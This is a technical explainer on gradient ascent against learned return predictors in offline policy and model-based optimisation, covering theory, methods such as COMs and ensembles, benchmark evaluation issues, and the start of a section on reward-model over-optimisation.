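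With 10,000 switches, 100 are special. If each switch is on with probability 1/2, the chance that a sample has all 100 on is about 10⁻³⁰. The samples therefore all score about 0.25, and a predictor that learns the formula 1/2 − s/(2n) is exactly right on every one of them. Its highest prediction is 0.5, with every switch off. That prediction is correct and nearly twice the best score in the data, but turning on only the special switches scores 1.

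This predictor produces no false gain. It fails only in comparison with the best possible score, the standard these theorems use. Balkanski and colleagues point out that matching the best sample is trivial, since the algorithm can return that sample. The impossibility results therefore rule out a general guarantee that ascent will get anywhere near the best possible policy, but they don't rule out beating the best training policy.

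In this example, if most samples had nearly every switch on, some would include all the special switches and expose them. Balkanski and Singer prevent this with a more complex function, in which another group of elements hides the difference in large samples. For any sampling distribution chosen in advance, no algorithm can then guarantee a score much closer than 1/2 to the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin between "everything on" and "everything off" achieves a gap of 1/2 on average without any data.

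### The convex case

In the switch example, the score jumps from about 0.5 to 1 when the last special switch goes on. As with the hill in Mountain Car, nothing in the data indicates the jump beforehand. A convex function has no such jumps. It is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Maximising a concave return, which is shaped like an upside-down bowl, is the same problem with the sign reversed.

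Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* that the number of samples needed for a useful result can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the function is easy to learn on average. They obtain strong limits even for functions with bounded slopes and for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere. Qian and colleagues explain that the position of the minimum depends on a hidden division of the dimensions into groups. The samples almost never reveal the part of that division that matters for finding the minimum, but they do reveal enough to predict the function's value at nearly every point.

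A simplified example with a concave return shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy has 10,000 weights, each between 0 and 1. Its return is the smaller of two numbers, m and 1.5(1 − g), where m is the average of all the weights and g is the average of a hidden half of them. Larger weights might make a robot faster while overheating half of its motors. In policies with random weights, m and g are both very close to 0.5, so the second number is about 0.75 and never affects the return. A predictor that learns Ĵ = m therefore gets both the return and its gradient exactly right on every training and test policy.

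Ascent on this predictor raises all the weights equally.

| Average weight | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Even among a million random policies, the best return would be only about 0.51. Ascent passes that almost at once, and the true return rises as much as predicted until the average weight reaches 0.6. After that, the true return falls to zero while the prediction rises to 1. Someone who knew the formula, but not which weights were in the hidden half, could do no better in expectation than to stop at 0.6. If they also knew the hidden half, they could get a return of 0.75 by setting those weights to 0.5 and the others to 1.

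These are worst cases, built to defeat every algorithm, so they do not imply that ascent must fail on a task like Swimmer, where it has succeeded. Balkanski and Singer also identify classes of convex functions for which a moderate number of samples is enough.

### Accuracy along the path

Balkanski and colleagues show that accuracy on every input is sufficient for optimisation but not necessary. If a learned coverage function is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the true one for every possible input, choosing the best site at each step keeps almost all of its 63% guarantee. To see why such accuracy isn't necessary, suppose a set's score equals the value of its single best element. Every sample that includes the best element overall gets the top score, so the samples identify it. An element that always appears beside better ones never affects a score, so its value stays unknown, but that value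 isn't needed to find the best element.

Additive functions, in which each element contributes a fixed amount, are also easy. Balkanski and colleagues compare the average score of samples that contain an element with the average of those that don't, then choose the elements with the largest differences. These differences are like slopes measured among ordinary samples, and they become less useful as the elements interact more. If an element can lose up to a fraction c of its value when others are present, the best possible guarantee is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the optimum, which is 100% when c = 0 and 40% when c = 0.5.

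Qian and colleagues look for a condition between average accuracy and accuracy everywhere. They require the predictor to be accurate only where the optimiser uses it. For an optimiser that compares values, the condition is

(1 − β) J(θ) ≤ Ĵ(θ) ≤ (1 + β) J(θ)

for every candidate θ that it evaluates, including those it rejects. The condition must hold with high probability over the random training data.

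They prove that this is enough for several discrete problems, including step-by-step selection on coverage functions. The required accuracy can be high, because errors compound. For ten selections, their formula guarantees 65% of the optimum when β is 0, 59% when β is 0.01 and 30% when β is 0.1. For 100 selections, errors of 1% reduce the guarantee from 63% to 31%.

Gradient ascent uses slopes instead of values, so its version of the condition is

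‖∇Ĵ(θ) − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ζ

at every policy where ascent computes a gradient. Qian and colleagues apply it to projected gradient descent on a convex function, which is equivalent to projected ascent on a concave return. "Projected" means that whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves to the nearest point inside it. Clipping each weight to a fixed interval, as Bohlinger and Peters did, is a projection of this kind.

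Let D be the largest distance between two permitted policies, G an upper limit on the length of the true gradient, and T the number of steps. With a suitable step size, the average of the policies along the path, θ̄, satisfies

J(θ*) − J(θ̄) ≤ (G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where θ* is the best permitted policy. If G = 10, D = 5, ζ = 0.4 and T = 10,000, the first term is 0.52 and the second is 2. More steps shrink the first term, but the second remains however long the ascent runs.

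The second term comes from concavity. If J is concave, the shortfall at any policy θ is at most ∇J(θ)·(θ* − θ). Replacing the true gradient with the predicted one changes this product by at most ζD, because the gradients differ by at most ζ and the two policies are at most D apart. The usual analysis of gradient ascent then bounds the product that uses the predicted gradient.

In the example with the hidden half, the gradient is exact until the average weight reaches 0.6. Beyond that, the gradient error is about 0.03. The permitted region is 100 units across, so ζD is about 3. This is more than any possible return, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

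The theorem does not directly cover most return predictors, because the return of a neural-network policy is not generally a concave function of its weights. The theorem's condition is also hard to check in advance, because the path depends on the predictor's own errors and the check would require true gradients along that path. Qian and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as motivation for their practical method, UGTL, which learns from artificial improvement paths, and not as proof that the method works.

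### Matching gradients instead of values

A bound on gradient errors can also limit false gains without assuming concavity. If the predicted and true gradients differ by at most ζ along a path of length L, the predicted and real gains differ by at most ζL. In the earlier example with 10,000 false slopes, ζ is 2.2 over the first ten units of time and the path is about 22 units long, which gives a bound of about 49. The actual difference was 42.

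*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result by Hoang and colleagues, which bounds an optimiser's shortfall in terms of the gap between the learned function's gradients and the true ones. A constant error in the predictions does not affect ascent, so training the predictor to match the true values is stricter than necessary. Hoang and colleagues' method, MATCH-OPT, therefore trains the predictor to match the gradients.

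True gradients are not in the data, so MATCH-OPT infers them from pairs of examples. For two policies θ and θ′ whose measured returns differ by Δz, it minimises the average of

(Δz − (θ′ − θ)·∫₀¹ ∇Ĵ(θ + t(θ′ − θ)) dt)².

The integral adds up the predictor's slope along the straight line from θ to θ′, so the whole product equals Ĵ(θ′) − Ĵ(θ). The loss therefore compares a predicted difference in return with a measured one.

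This limits how much the method can correct. If the pairs were drawn independently at random from the data, the average loss would be exactly twice the variance of the prediction error, which is ordinary squared error except that it ignores a constant offset. Any further benefit has to come from how the pairs are chosen. Qian and colleagues report that MATCH-OPT takes them from artificial sequences that rise from low scores to high ones. Pairs of training policies also can't reveal a slope in a direction in which those policies never differ.

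Fadhel and colleagues trained a network on up to 8,000 samples of a standard four-dimensional test function and compared the network's gradients with the function's true gradients at 2,000 other points. The gradient error rose considerably as they reduced the training data. A typical policy has thousands of weights, far more than the four dimensions tested here.

### Ranking good policies above bad ones

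An even weaker requirement is that the predictor rank policies correctly. If three policies have returns of 40, 60 and 90, predictions of 20, 30 and 45 are far too low but still identify the best one. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that order matters more than accurate values. They define the ranking error as the probability that the predictor fails to score a randomly drawn near-optimal design above a randomly drawn worse one.

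Low squared error leads to a low ranking error only if the two groups are well separated. Suppose the true scores in every pair differ by at least γ. The predictor can misorder a pair only if at least one of its two errors is γ/2 or more, which gives

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²)(M₁ + M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the mean squared errors on the near-optimal designs and on the rest. If both are 1 and γ is 10, the ranking error is at most 8%. If γ is 2, the bound is 200%, which says nothing.

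Lyu and colleagues derive a bound without γ for a predictor trained directly to rank pairs of designs. The bound is the sum of the ranking error on the training pairs, two standard terms for the flexibility of the model and the amount of data, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. They identify the mismatch as the main source of error. They conclude that when near-optimal designs lie far enough from the training data, no method using only those data can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

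The claim that ranking beats regression is less secure. The corresponding theorem for squared error has no mismatch term, even though low error on the training data doesn't ensure low error on near-optimal designs missing from that data. Both results are also upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller.

Ranking error is an average over policies, so one badly overrated policy among a million barely changes it, but ascent may lead to exactly that policy. If the predictor ordered all policies correctly, it would be an increasing function of the true return, and its gradient would point in the same direction as the true return's gradient wherever it was not zero. In the example with the hidden half, the predictor orders all the random policies correctly but still leads ascent to a return of zero.

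### Functional critics

None of these conditions shows, during an ascent, when the gradient has become unreliable. Bai and colleagues derive a warning signal, but only under strong assumptions. They use the term "functional critic" for a value function that takes the policy as an input. Their critic, Q̂(π, s, a), has the same inputs as Faccio and colleagues' Q(s, a, θ).

Their theory assumes a task with finitely many states and actions, in which every policy keeps visiting all the states. The other main assumptions are:

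- **Linear features.** There is a known list of d features, φ^π(s, a), that depends on the policy as well as the state and action. The true value of every policy is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights ξ* for all policies: Q^π(s, a) = ⟨φ^π(s, a), ξ*⟩.
- **Completeness.** Take any such weighted sum and update it by one step, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The result is approximately another weighted sum of the same features.
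- **Compatible gradients.** At the policy where the algorithm evaluates the critic, a small error in value implies a small error in the gradient.

The features must also change smoothly with the policy. Linearity is the strongest assumption, because it implies that evaluating one policy provides information about all the others. Bai and colleagues defend it as a local approximation, since a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region.

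Their algorithm starts by choosing a reference policy and estimating ξ* from data. With that estimate fixed, it takes ascent steps and computes a trust metric, Δ, after each one. When Δ exceeds 2, the current policy becomes the new reference and the algorithm evaluates the critic again. Apart from a constant factor, the expected gradient error is at most

Δ × ε̄,

where ε̄ limits the evaluation error at the reference policy.

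The metric measures how strongly the current policy depends on features that the reference policy rarely produced. Suppose two features have average squares of 1 and 0.01 under the reference policy. A wrong weight on the second feature hardly affects the reference policy's predicted value, so an evaluation that limits the first weight's error to 0.1 may leave an error of 1 in the second. In a simplified version of Δ, a policy with feature values a and b amplifies the evaluation error by √(a² + 100b²). If a² + b² = 1, this factor is 1 for a policy that uses only the first feature, 10 for one that uses only the second, and more than 2 once b exceeds about 0.17. The actual metric applies the same weighting to the features and to their rates of change with the policy, and takes the larger result.

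Δ therefore tends to grow as the policy moves away from the reference. Δ measures distance in features, so a large change in the weights may not count as a large move if it barely changes the features.

The algorithm can sometimes re-evaluate the critic without new episodes. A separate metric, C, measures how poorly the existing data cover the features that matter for the new reference policy, and the algorithm collects data with that policy only when C is too high. With a fixed dataset, one could keep moving the reference policy only until C became too high.

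Bai and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the average squared length of the true gradient along the path falls towards a floor proportional to ε̄². The policies therefore approach a region where the true return is nearly flat, which could be around a local peak well below the best possible return. The theorem for concave returns instead compares the result with the best permitted policy.

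### What the Dog and Humanoid results test

Bai and colleagues tested a neural system on simulated dogs and humanoids. This system is separate from the theory and never computes Δ. It trains ten policies and ten critics together, and each critic uses 512 learned probing states. Each policy update follows the gradient of a randomly chosen critic, and the critics receive ten updates for each policy update.

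The eight tasks were standing, walking and running for the humanoid, and standing, walking, trotting, running and fetching for the dog. The system matched or beat strengthened versions of SAC and TD3, which also had ten critics and ten critic updates per policy update. The comparison uses mean returns over four runs, and the system used the same settings for every task.

It is unclear how much the policy input contributes, partly because the system differs from its competitors in other ways, such as using a group of policies and choosing critics at random. It also uses each stored step to train every critic on all ten policies, so the comparison does not hold total computation equal. Testing the same system without the policy input would have helped separate these effects.

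A smaller experiment on the dog-walking task tested a neural approximation of C. When the estimate of C was low, the system reused old data instead of running a new episode. It needed fewer environment steps to learn than the original system, but there were only four runs, and the researchers switched the rule on at different times in different runs. They leave a neural version of Δ to future work, and suggest building it into the ascent so that the policy changes more slowly where the critic's gradient is less reliable.

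## Ways to keep ascent from exploiting errors

Most practical methods use simpler restraints than the trust metric Δ. Some need only the original data, and either make the predictor's estimates more conservative for unfamiliar policies or keep the climb close to the training policies. Others run some of the policies found during the climb and use the measured returns to stop the climb or correct the predictor.

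### The Hopper controller

Offline model-based optimisation is the search for a high-scoring design using only a fixed set of designs and their scores. A design can be a molecule, a robot's body or a policy. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gave the field a standard set of eight tasks. In one, the Hopper controller task, a design is a policy's 5,126 weights and its score is the policy's return.

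The data for the Hopper task come from 32 policies trained with PPO for a million time steps each, with weights saved every 10,000 steps. Each of the 3,200 saved policies was run for one episode of up to 1,000 steps. The benchmark rescales scores so that the lowest in a task's full dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. It withholds the best designs from the training data in most tasks but not in Hopper, so the best Hopper training policy scores 1.

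The table compares plain ascent with two ensemble methods and with conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues designed to lower a predictor's overestimates. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the scores are averages over eight trials.

| Method | Hopper, best of 128 | Hopper, median of 128 | Ant body, best of 128 | DNA binding, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the training data | 1.00 | – | 0.57 | 0.44 |
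| Plain ascent | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Ascent on the lowest of five predictions | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Ascent on the average of five predictions | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| COMs | 2.06 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, the best COMs policy scored about twice as high as the best training policy, while the best policy from plain ascent scored barely higher than the best training policy. But under every method, the median policy scored far lower than the best training policy. Finding the best policy requires running all 128, which takes at least 128 new episodes.

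The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of COMs' penalty, because plain ascent took 200 steps and COMs took 50. Trabucco and colleagues show in their COMs paper that plain ascent can do well when stopped after a hand-picked number of steps, but that its designs soon get worse if it continues. Some of COMs' advantage may therefore come from stopping earlier.

Both methods first rescale the weights so that each has the same spread across the training data, which by itself mildly restrains ascent. In the earlier example with 10,000 false slopes, the training policies varied by about 10 in the useful weight and by about 0.1 in each of the others. In units of spread, the true slope becomes 10 and each false slope becomes 0.002. The real share of the predicted gain at the start rises from 20% to over 99.9%, because ascent now barely changes the weights that varied little in the training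 data. However, ascent would also be slow to reach a good policy that needed a large change in one of those weights.

### Why later studies dropped the task

*Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) left out the Hopper task because the recorded scores did not match new evaluations of the same policies. The recorded returns ran from about 88 to 1,362, but the highest return on re-evaluation was 787, or about 0.55 on the benchmark's scale. The data were also very uneven, with only six of the 3,200 policies scoring above 0.5. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) excluded the task because of the same fault, but *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) kept it.

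Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *ROMO*, traced the disagreement to an evaluator that was given the original weights instead of the rescaled ones it required. The Hopper scores in the table are therefore weak evidence about how far any method passed the best training policy, because that policy's value of 1 is in doubt.

Chen and colleagues corrected the scores and kept the task, arguing that it was valuable because it had few examples and very many dimensions. They started from the 128 worst policies, held some of the weights fixed, and climbed for 250 steps. The average return rose from 144 to 288 with plain ascent and to 285 with COMs. The best policy's return averaged 1,443 with plain ascent and 1,139 with COMs, but the standard deviations over five runs were 947 and 712, too large to tell which method was better. COMs no longer had a clear advantage, though the low starting points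 may have contributed to this as well as the corrected scores.

### How COMs lower the overestimates

COMs find overrated policies by climbing the predictor while it is still in training. The procedure is:

1. Start from training policies and climb the current predictor for 50 steps.
2. Collect the policies at the ends of these climbs and treat them as likely to be overrated.
3. Update the predictor to fit the measured returns, while lowering its predictions for the climbed policies relative to those for the training policies.
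4. Repeat, because the updated predictor may overrate different policies.
5. Freeze the finished predictor and climb it for 50 steps from the best training policies.

No one measures the returns of the climbed policies, so the method lowers their predictions even when they are correct. With r for a measured return, the training loss is

½ E_data[(Ĵ(θ) − r)²] + α (E_climbed[Ĵ(θ)] − E_data[Ĵ(θ)]).

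The second bracket is the average predicted gain of the climbs, since each climb starts from a training policy. A larger α penalises this gain more heavily. Choosing α by hand would be hard without test episodes, so the algorithm adjusts it during training to keep the average predicted gain below a limit, τ. On tasks with continuous designs, Trabucco and colleagues set τ to half a standard deviation of the training scores.

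The penalty cannot distinguish real gains from false ones, but the data protect some slopes better than others. Suppose the predictor is a straight-line function of the weights. Let v be the variance of the training policies in some direction, and let s be the step size times the number of steps. At the end of training, the penalty has multiplied the slope in that direction by

v / (v + αs).

If αs = 1, the predictor keeps 80% of its slope in a direction where the training policies have a variance of 4, and about 1% where the variance is 0.01. It keeps none in a direction where the policies do not differ. The Hopper data leave more than 1,900 such directions, where the predictor's slopes would otherwise be arbitrary. But COMs also remove the slope if the return truly rises in one of those directions.

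Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently large α and under several assumptions about the network, the average prediction for the policies that ascent produces is no higher than their average true score. Individual policies can still be overrated, and choosing the policy with the highest prediction favours overrated ones.

The final climb uses the same number of steps as the training climbs, so it stays in the region where the penalty was applied. In the team's tests, COMs' scores stayed high over many more steps, while plain ascent's scores fell. COMs also needed fewer true evaluations. On Hopper, they came close to their best result with 55 evaluated policies, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own best, which was lower. Raising τ made the climbs steadier even though it should weaken the restraint, and the paper does not explain why.

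### Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

An ensemble is a group of predictors trained separately on the same task. If they start from different random weights, their false slopes will often differ, so averaging their predictions cancels some of the error. Averaging five predictors with independent false slopes cuts the squared false slope to one fifth. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, without rescaling, this would raise the real share of the predicted gain at the start from 20% to 56%, and the peak true gain from 12.5 to 62.5.

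Ensembles should therefore help most where the data don't determine the predictor's slopes, as in the directions along which the Hopper data don't vary. This fits the table, where averaging five predictors raised the best Hopper score from 1.04 to 1.59. Ensembles help much less when every predictor makes the same mistake. In the example with the hidden half of the weights, every accurate predictor would learn the same formula, so averaging them would change nothing.

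The disagreement between predictors can also serve as a penalty. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average prediction:

LCB(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ).

Suppose five predictors give one policy returns of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, and give another 30, 40, 65, 75 and 90. The averages are 50 and 60, so the second policy looks better, but the standard deviations are about 1.6 and 25. Subtracting one standard deviation (β = 1) gives lower bounds of about 48 and 35, so the first policy ranks higher. Ascent on the lower bound likewise avoids directions in which the predictors' disagreement grows faster than their average prediction.

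The lower bound can reject the best policy, because the predictors may disagree about it. It would reject the second policy even if that policy's true return were 90. A smaller β would accept more such policies, but the training data can't be used to determine the right β for policies far from the data.

Yang and colleagues obtain a lower bound from a single diffusion model, a network that generates possible scores for a design by gradually removing random noise. They draw 256 scores for each design and set β to 1. During training, they also penalise predictions well above the average score of the ten nearest training designs, and they require greater uncertainty the farther a design is from those neighbours. Instead of gradient ascent, they use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects designs.

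The method had the best average rank among 24, but the distance penalty contributed only part of the result. On the Ant body task, the full method scored 0.98. It scored 0.95 without the distance penalty, and 0.93 when a second set of training terms, which improve the averages and rankings, was also removed. Plain ascent scored 0.29, so most of the improvement on this task must come from other differences, such as the diffusion model, the lower bound or the evolutionary search.

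### Keeping designs near the data

Another approach restricts where the search may go without changing the predictor. Clipping the weights, as Bohlinger and Peters did, is a simple version, and KL penalties on language models have a similar purpose. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network, the source critic, to score training designs higher than proposed ones. Because the critic's score is limited in how steeply it can change, the difference between the two groups' average scores measures how far apart the groups are.

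Let c(θ) be the critic's score for a design and c̄ its average over the training designs. The ideal rule would maximise the predicted score subject to c(θ) ≥ c̄, so that each proposal looks at least as typical of the data as the average training design. That rule is hard to enforce directly, so Yao and colleagues maximise

Ĵ(θ) + λ(c(θ) − c̄).

With λ = 0, the search is ordinary optimisation of the predictor, and with a very large λ it mostly imitates the data. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search by approximately calculating which of 200 settings gives the best trade-off.

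The requirement can be strict, because many training designs are less typical than average. In data like the Hopper set, where few policies do well, the best training policies could fail it. A much better policy that behaves unlike most of the data would be even more likely to fail.

Published results for the source critic vary widely. Yao and colleagues combined it with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses candidates using a statistical model of the scores. In their own comparison, this combination had the best average rank when each method could propose 128 designs, 3.0 against 4.6 for the runner-up. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the same combination had an average rank of 15.0 out of 24 and scored 0.22 on the Ant body task, lower than plain ascent. The tasks and competing methods differed, so an average rank from one comparison is a poor guide to performance on a new task.

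### Learning sequences of improvements

Some methods learn from sequences of improving designs instead of simply following a predictor's gradient. UGTL, by Qian and colleagues, builds these sequences from the data, moving between nearby designs from lower scores to higher ones. It chooses each next design partly by a predictor's gradient, accounting for the predictor's uncertainty. It then trains a diffusion model on whole sequences, uses it to generate new designs, and clusters the results so that the final proposals differ from one another.

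UGTL had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Much of this seems to come from how it builds sequences, since using its sequences in three older methods improved their results in almost every case. But the sequences still come from the fixed dataset, so if every path of improvement there leads towards a moderately good kind of policy, the model has no examples of a path to a better kind.

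*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial examples to try to make up for these missing ones. It fits many smooth functions to the data under different assumptions and finds low-scoring and high-scoring designs for each function. It then trains a model to turn the low-scoring designs into the high-scoring ones and applies it to the best real designs. The method came second in Yang and colleagues' comparison, with an average rank of 5.0. Its usefulness far from the data depends on whether the artificial functions resemble the true one there. If they are all smooth and the true return jumps, as in Mountain Car, they would not show where the jump is.

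### A case where plain ascent did well

Restraints are not always necessary. In one Design-Bench task, the goal is to design an eight-letter piece of regulatory DNA that binds strongly to a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off. The training data contain 32,898 sequences, the lower-scoring half of all possible ones. The best of these scores 0.44, while plain ascent reached 0.98 and COMs reached 0.97. The median proposal scored 0.61 for plain ascent and 0.50 for COMs, both above the best training sequence.

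Starting from bad sequences made little difference. When Chen and colleagues began with the 128 lowest-scoring sequences, which averaged 0.08, plain ascent's best result was 0.99. COMs again did almost as well.

Ascent has little room to go wrong on this task. Each letter has only four options, so the search cannot drift indefinitely far from the data. Any sequence has 24 neighbours that differ from it by one letter and 252 that differ by two. Half of all sequences are in the training data, so an unseen sequence usually has close relatives there. The task tests extrapolation to higher scores but hardly tests extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs. A Hopper policy has 5,126 continuous weights, and no dataset could cover the possible policies nearly as well.

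In Yang and colleagues' wider comparison, which did not include Hopper, plain ascent had an average rank of 14.0, slightly better than COMs' 15.3. COMs scored higher on four of the six tasks, and by a large margin on the Ant body task. But they scored much lower on choosing the mixture of training data for a language model, with 0.82 against plain ascent's 1.00. That task has only five inputs, so there are few directions in which the predictor's slope can be false.

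### The cost of caution

Trabucco and colleagues explain in their benchmark paper that leaving the training data makes errors more likely, but that finding a design better than any in the data usually requires leaving it at least a little. In the earlier example of a policy with a single weight, x, and a true return of 20x − x², the training policies lie between x = 0 and x = 2. A restraint that kept ascent within that range would limit the return to 36, while the true optimum is 100 at x = 10.

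Suppose the predictor is a straight line and uses COMs' settings for continuous tasks. Without the penalty, 50 steps from x = 2 reach about x = 3.4 and a true return of 57. With the penalty, the slope falls by more than half, and the same 50 steps reach only about x = 2.6 and a true return of 46. The predicted gain is then 5, while the real gain is 10. The penalty made the prediction safe, but here going further would have raised the return.

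Without the penalty, a longer climb at the same step size would do better still for a while, reaching a return of about 95 after 200 steps. But after roughly 550 steps, the return would fall below that of the best training policy. The data between 0 and 2 barely show the curve, so they give little indication of whether to stop after 50, 200 or 500 steps.

Caution does more harm when the climb starts from a poor policy. Chen and colleagues point out that a climb from one of the best designs may miss a better one but already has a good fallback. A climb from a mediocre design often has to pass through designs unlike the training data to reach a good one, even if the good one resembles that data. An overly cautious predictor can score those intermediate designs too low and block the climb.

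Chen and colleagues observed what looked like this problem on a test function with three inputs, only two of which the methods could change. COMs often stopped at points that were not peaks of the true function, and they suspect that the penalty had pushed some predictions too low. COMs still averaged a final score of 1.13, against 0.99 for plain ascent, which tended to stop at the nearest minor peak. Chen and colleagues' own method scored 1.82. It looks up similar training examples to help estimate each score, and its only form of caution is to keep the predictor from exceeding that estimate. Harb and colleagues' ascents start from random policies, which makes them more exposed to false valleys than ascents that start from the best training policy.

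### Measuring returns during the climb

Test episodes can show when a climb has gone too far. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, the true gain peaks at 12.5 when t = 25. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 10 and an experimenter runs 20 episodes every five units of time, the standard error of each average is about 2.2.

At that precision, the checks cannot locate the peak exactly, but an approximate location is enough because every policy between t = 15 and t = 35 is within 2 of the best. The greater danger is stopping too early because of one unlucky check. A sensible rule is to continue until the measured return is below the highest so far by, say, two standard errors of the difference, and then go back to the policy with the highest measurement. Here that means a drop of about 6.3, which would usually appear by t = 45. The rule would use about 200 episodes, including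 20 for the starting policy.

In a simulator, running both policies from the same starting states can make the comparison more precise. Fitting a smooth curve through the measurements also helps, because neighbouring policies on a climb have similar returns.

Stopping keeps the best policy found during one climb but doesn't correct the predictor's errors, so another climb from a similar starting policy would be misled in the same way. Refitting adds the measured policies to the training data and retrains the predictor before the climb continues.

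Measuring the return of a policy found during the climb can be very informative, because it exposes errors that mostly cancel out in random test policies. In the example, the predicted gain at t = 25 is 125, of which 100 comes from the false slopes.

Suppose the original data hold the useful slope at its correct value of 1, and refitting spreads the correction evenly over the other 10,000 weights. To match the measured gain of 12.5, the refitted predictor must attribute a loss of 12.5 to those weights instead of a gain of 100. The predicted slope for each one, in the direction it has moved, therefore changes from 0.02 to −0.0025. If the climb continues from t = 25, it will keep improving the useful weight and start moving the others back. The true slope for each of the others is −0.005 at that point, so the refitted slope has the correct sign but is half the true size.

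Refitting may work less well for a neural network. One new example among thousands can have little effect on training, so the algorithm may need to sample recent policies more often, as Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues' did. Further climbing may also lead to errors in directions that the first climb didn't take. The experimenter therefore has to keep climbing, measuring and refitting, as Faccio and colleagues' main algorithms do.

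### Fresh episodes for the final score

Estimating a policy's return from the episodes used to select it tends to overstate that return, and Harb and colleagues' stopping rule is an example. If the five policies between t = 15 and t = 35 had equal returns, the highest of their five measured averages would be too high by about 2.6 on average, even with 20 episodes per policy, and by nearly 12 with one episode per policy.

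Hopper scores in Design-Bench are biased upward. The benchmark runs each of the 128 proposed policies for one episode and reports the highest return, so the same episode both selects the best policy and supplies its score. If all 128 policies had the same true return, the reported score would exceed it by about 2.6 standard deviations of the episode return.

The remedy is to run the chosen policy in new episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, the mean return over 100 new episodes has a standard error of 1. The experimenter must run these episodes after tuning the step size, the penalty or the stopping rule. If the result is disappointing and the experimenter switches to another policy, these episodes have become part of the selection, and the new policy needs its own new episodes.

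The best training policy also needs a fresh evaluation on new episodes. Its recorded return is the highest among many policies, so it probably includes some luck. Comparing that return with an unbiased score for the climbed policy could hide a real improvement.

On a benchmark like the Hopper task, the experimenter could test the policies in stages. All 128 would run for one episode each, the best eight for another 20 episodes each, and the winner for 100 fresh episodes. This would take 388 episodes, whereas running every policy 100 times would take 12,800.

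### Comparing the costs

The table shows what several procedures require for a single climb of 400 steps, the length Harb and colleagues used for cart-pole policies with a hidden layer.

| Procedure | New episodes |
|---|---|
| Climb without measuring | 0 |
| Run every policy once | 400 |
| Run 20 episodes at every 40th step | 200 |
| Run one episode every ten steps and refit | 40 |
| Test one final policy afresh | 100 |

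Collecting the training data usually takes far more resources than any of these. Climbing without measurements is most justified when someone else collected the data, or when a bad policy could damage equipment or hurt people.

The figure of 40 assumes a 400-step climb with one episode for every ten ascent steps, as in Faccio and colleagues' basic algorithm. A single episode is a noisy measurement, so the method normally needs many more cycles than 40. It can still use far fewer episodes overall. On Swimmer, it reached an average return of 350 after about 1,000 episodes, whereas Harb and colleagues' best ascent reached about 250 on a predictor trained with one million. The policies and predictors differed, but the gap suggests that episodes run near the climb are far more useful than episodes run with random policies.

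When each test is risky, the distance the policy has moved since the last test matters more than the number of episodes. The experimenter can use a restraint from the offline methods to keep each stretch of the climb short, then compare the measured and predicted gains. If they roughly agree, the next stretch can be longer. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, the predicted gain at t = 10 is 50 but the true gain is 8, so the experimenter should refit the predictor before going further, even though the policy is still improving.

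## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Researchers have tested return predictors on only a few tasks. They have studied a similar problem much more closely in reward models, which score text or behaviour instead of whole policies. There too, an optimiser can find real improvements well beyond the training data, but it can also raise the predicted score while the true score falls.

### Scores from comparisons

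Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, but people can usually choose the better of two answers. A reward model is a neural network that learns from such choices to give every output a score, r. The usual training method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers output B to output A with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If B scores 1 higher than A, the probability that B is chosen over A is 73%, and if B scores 2 higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would fit the choices equally well.

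An optimiser then looks for a policy that earns high scores. When the policy is a language model, it takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible response. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

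Both methods move the distribution of responses away from that of the starting policy, π₀. The standard measure of this movement is the KL divergence already used for training binned predictors, now applied to the optimised policy π:

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the average runs over responses y from the optimised policy. The unit is the nat. If the optimised policy always gives one particular response, which the starting policy gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses. Many systems also subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. This is a KL penalty.

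### Policies better than their demonstrations

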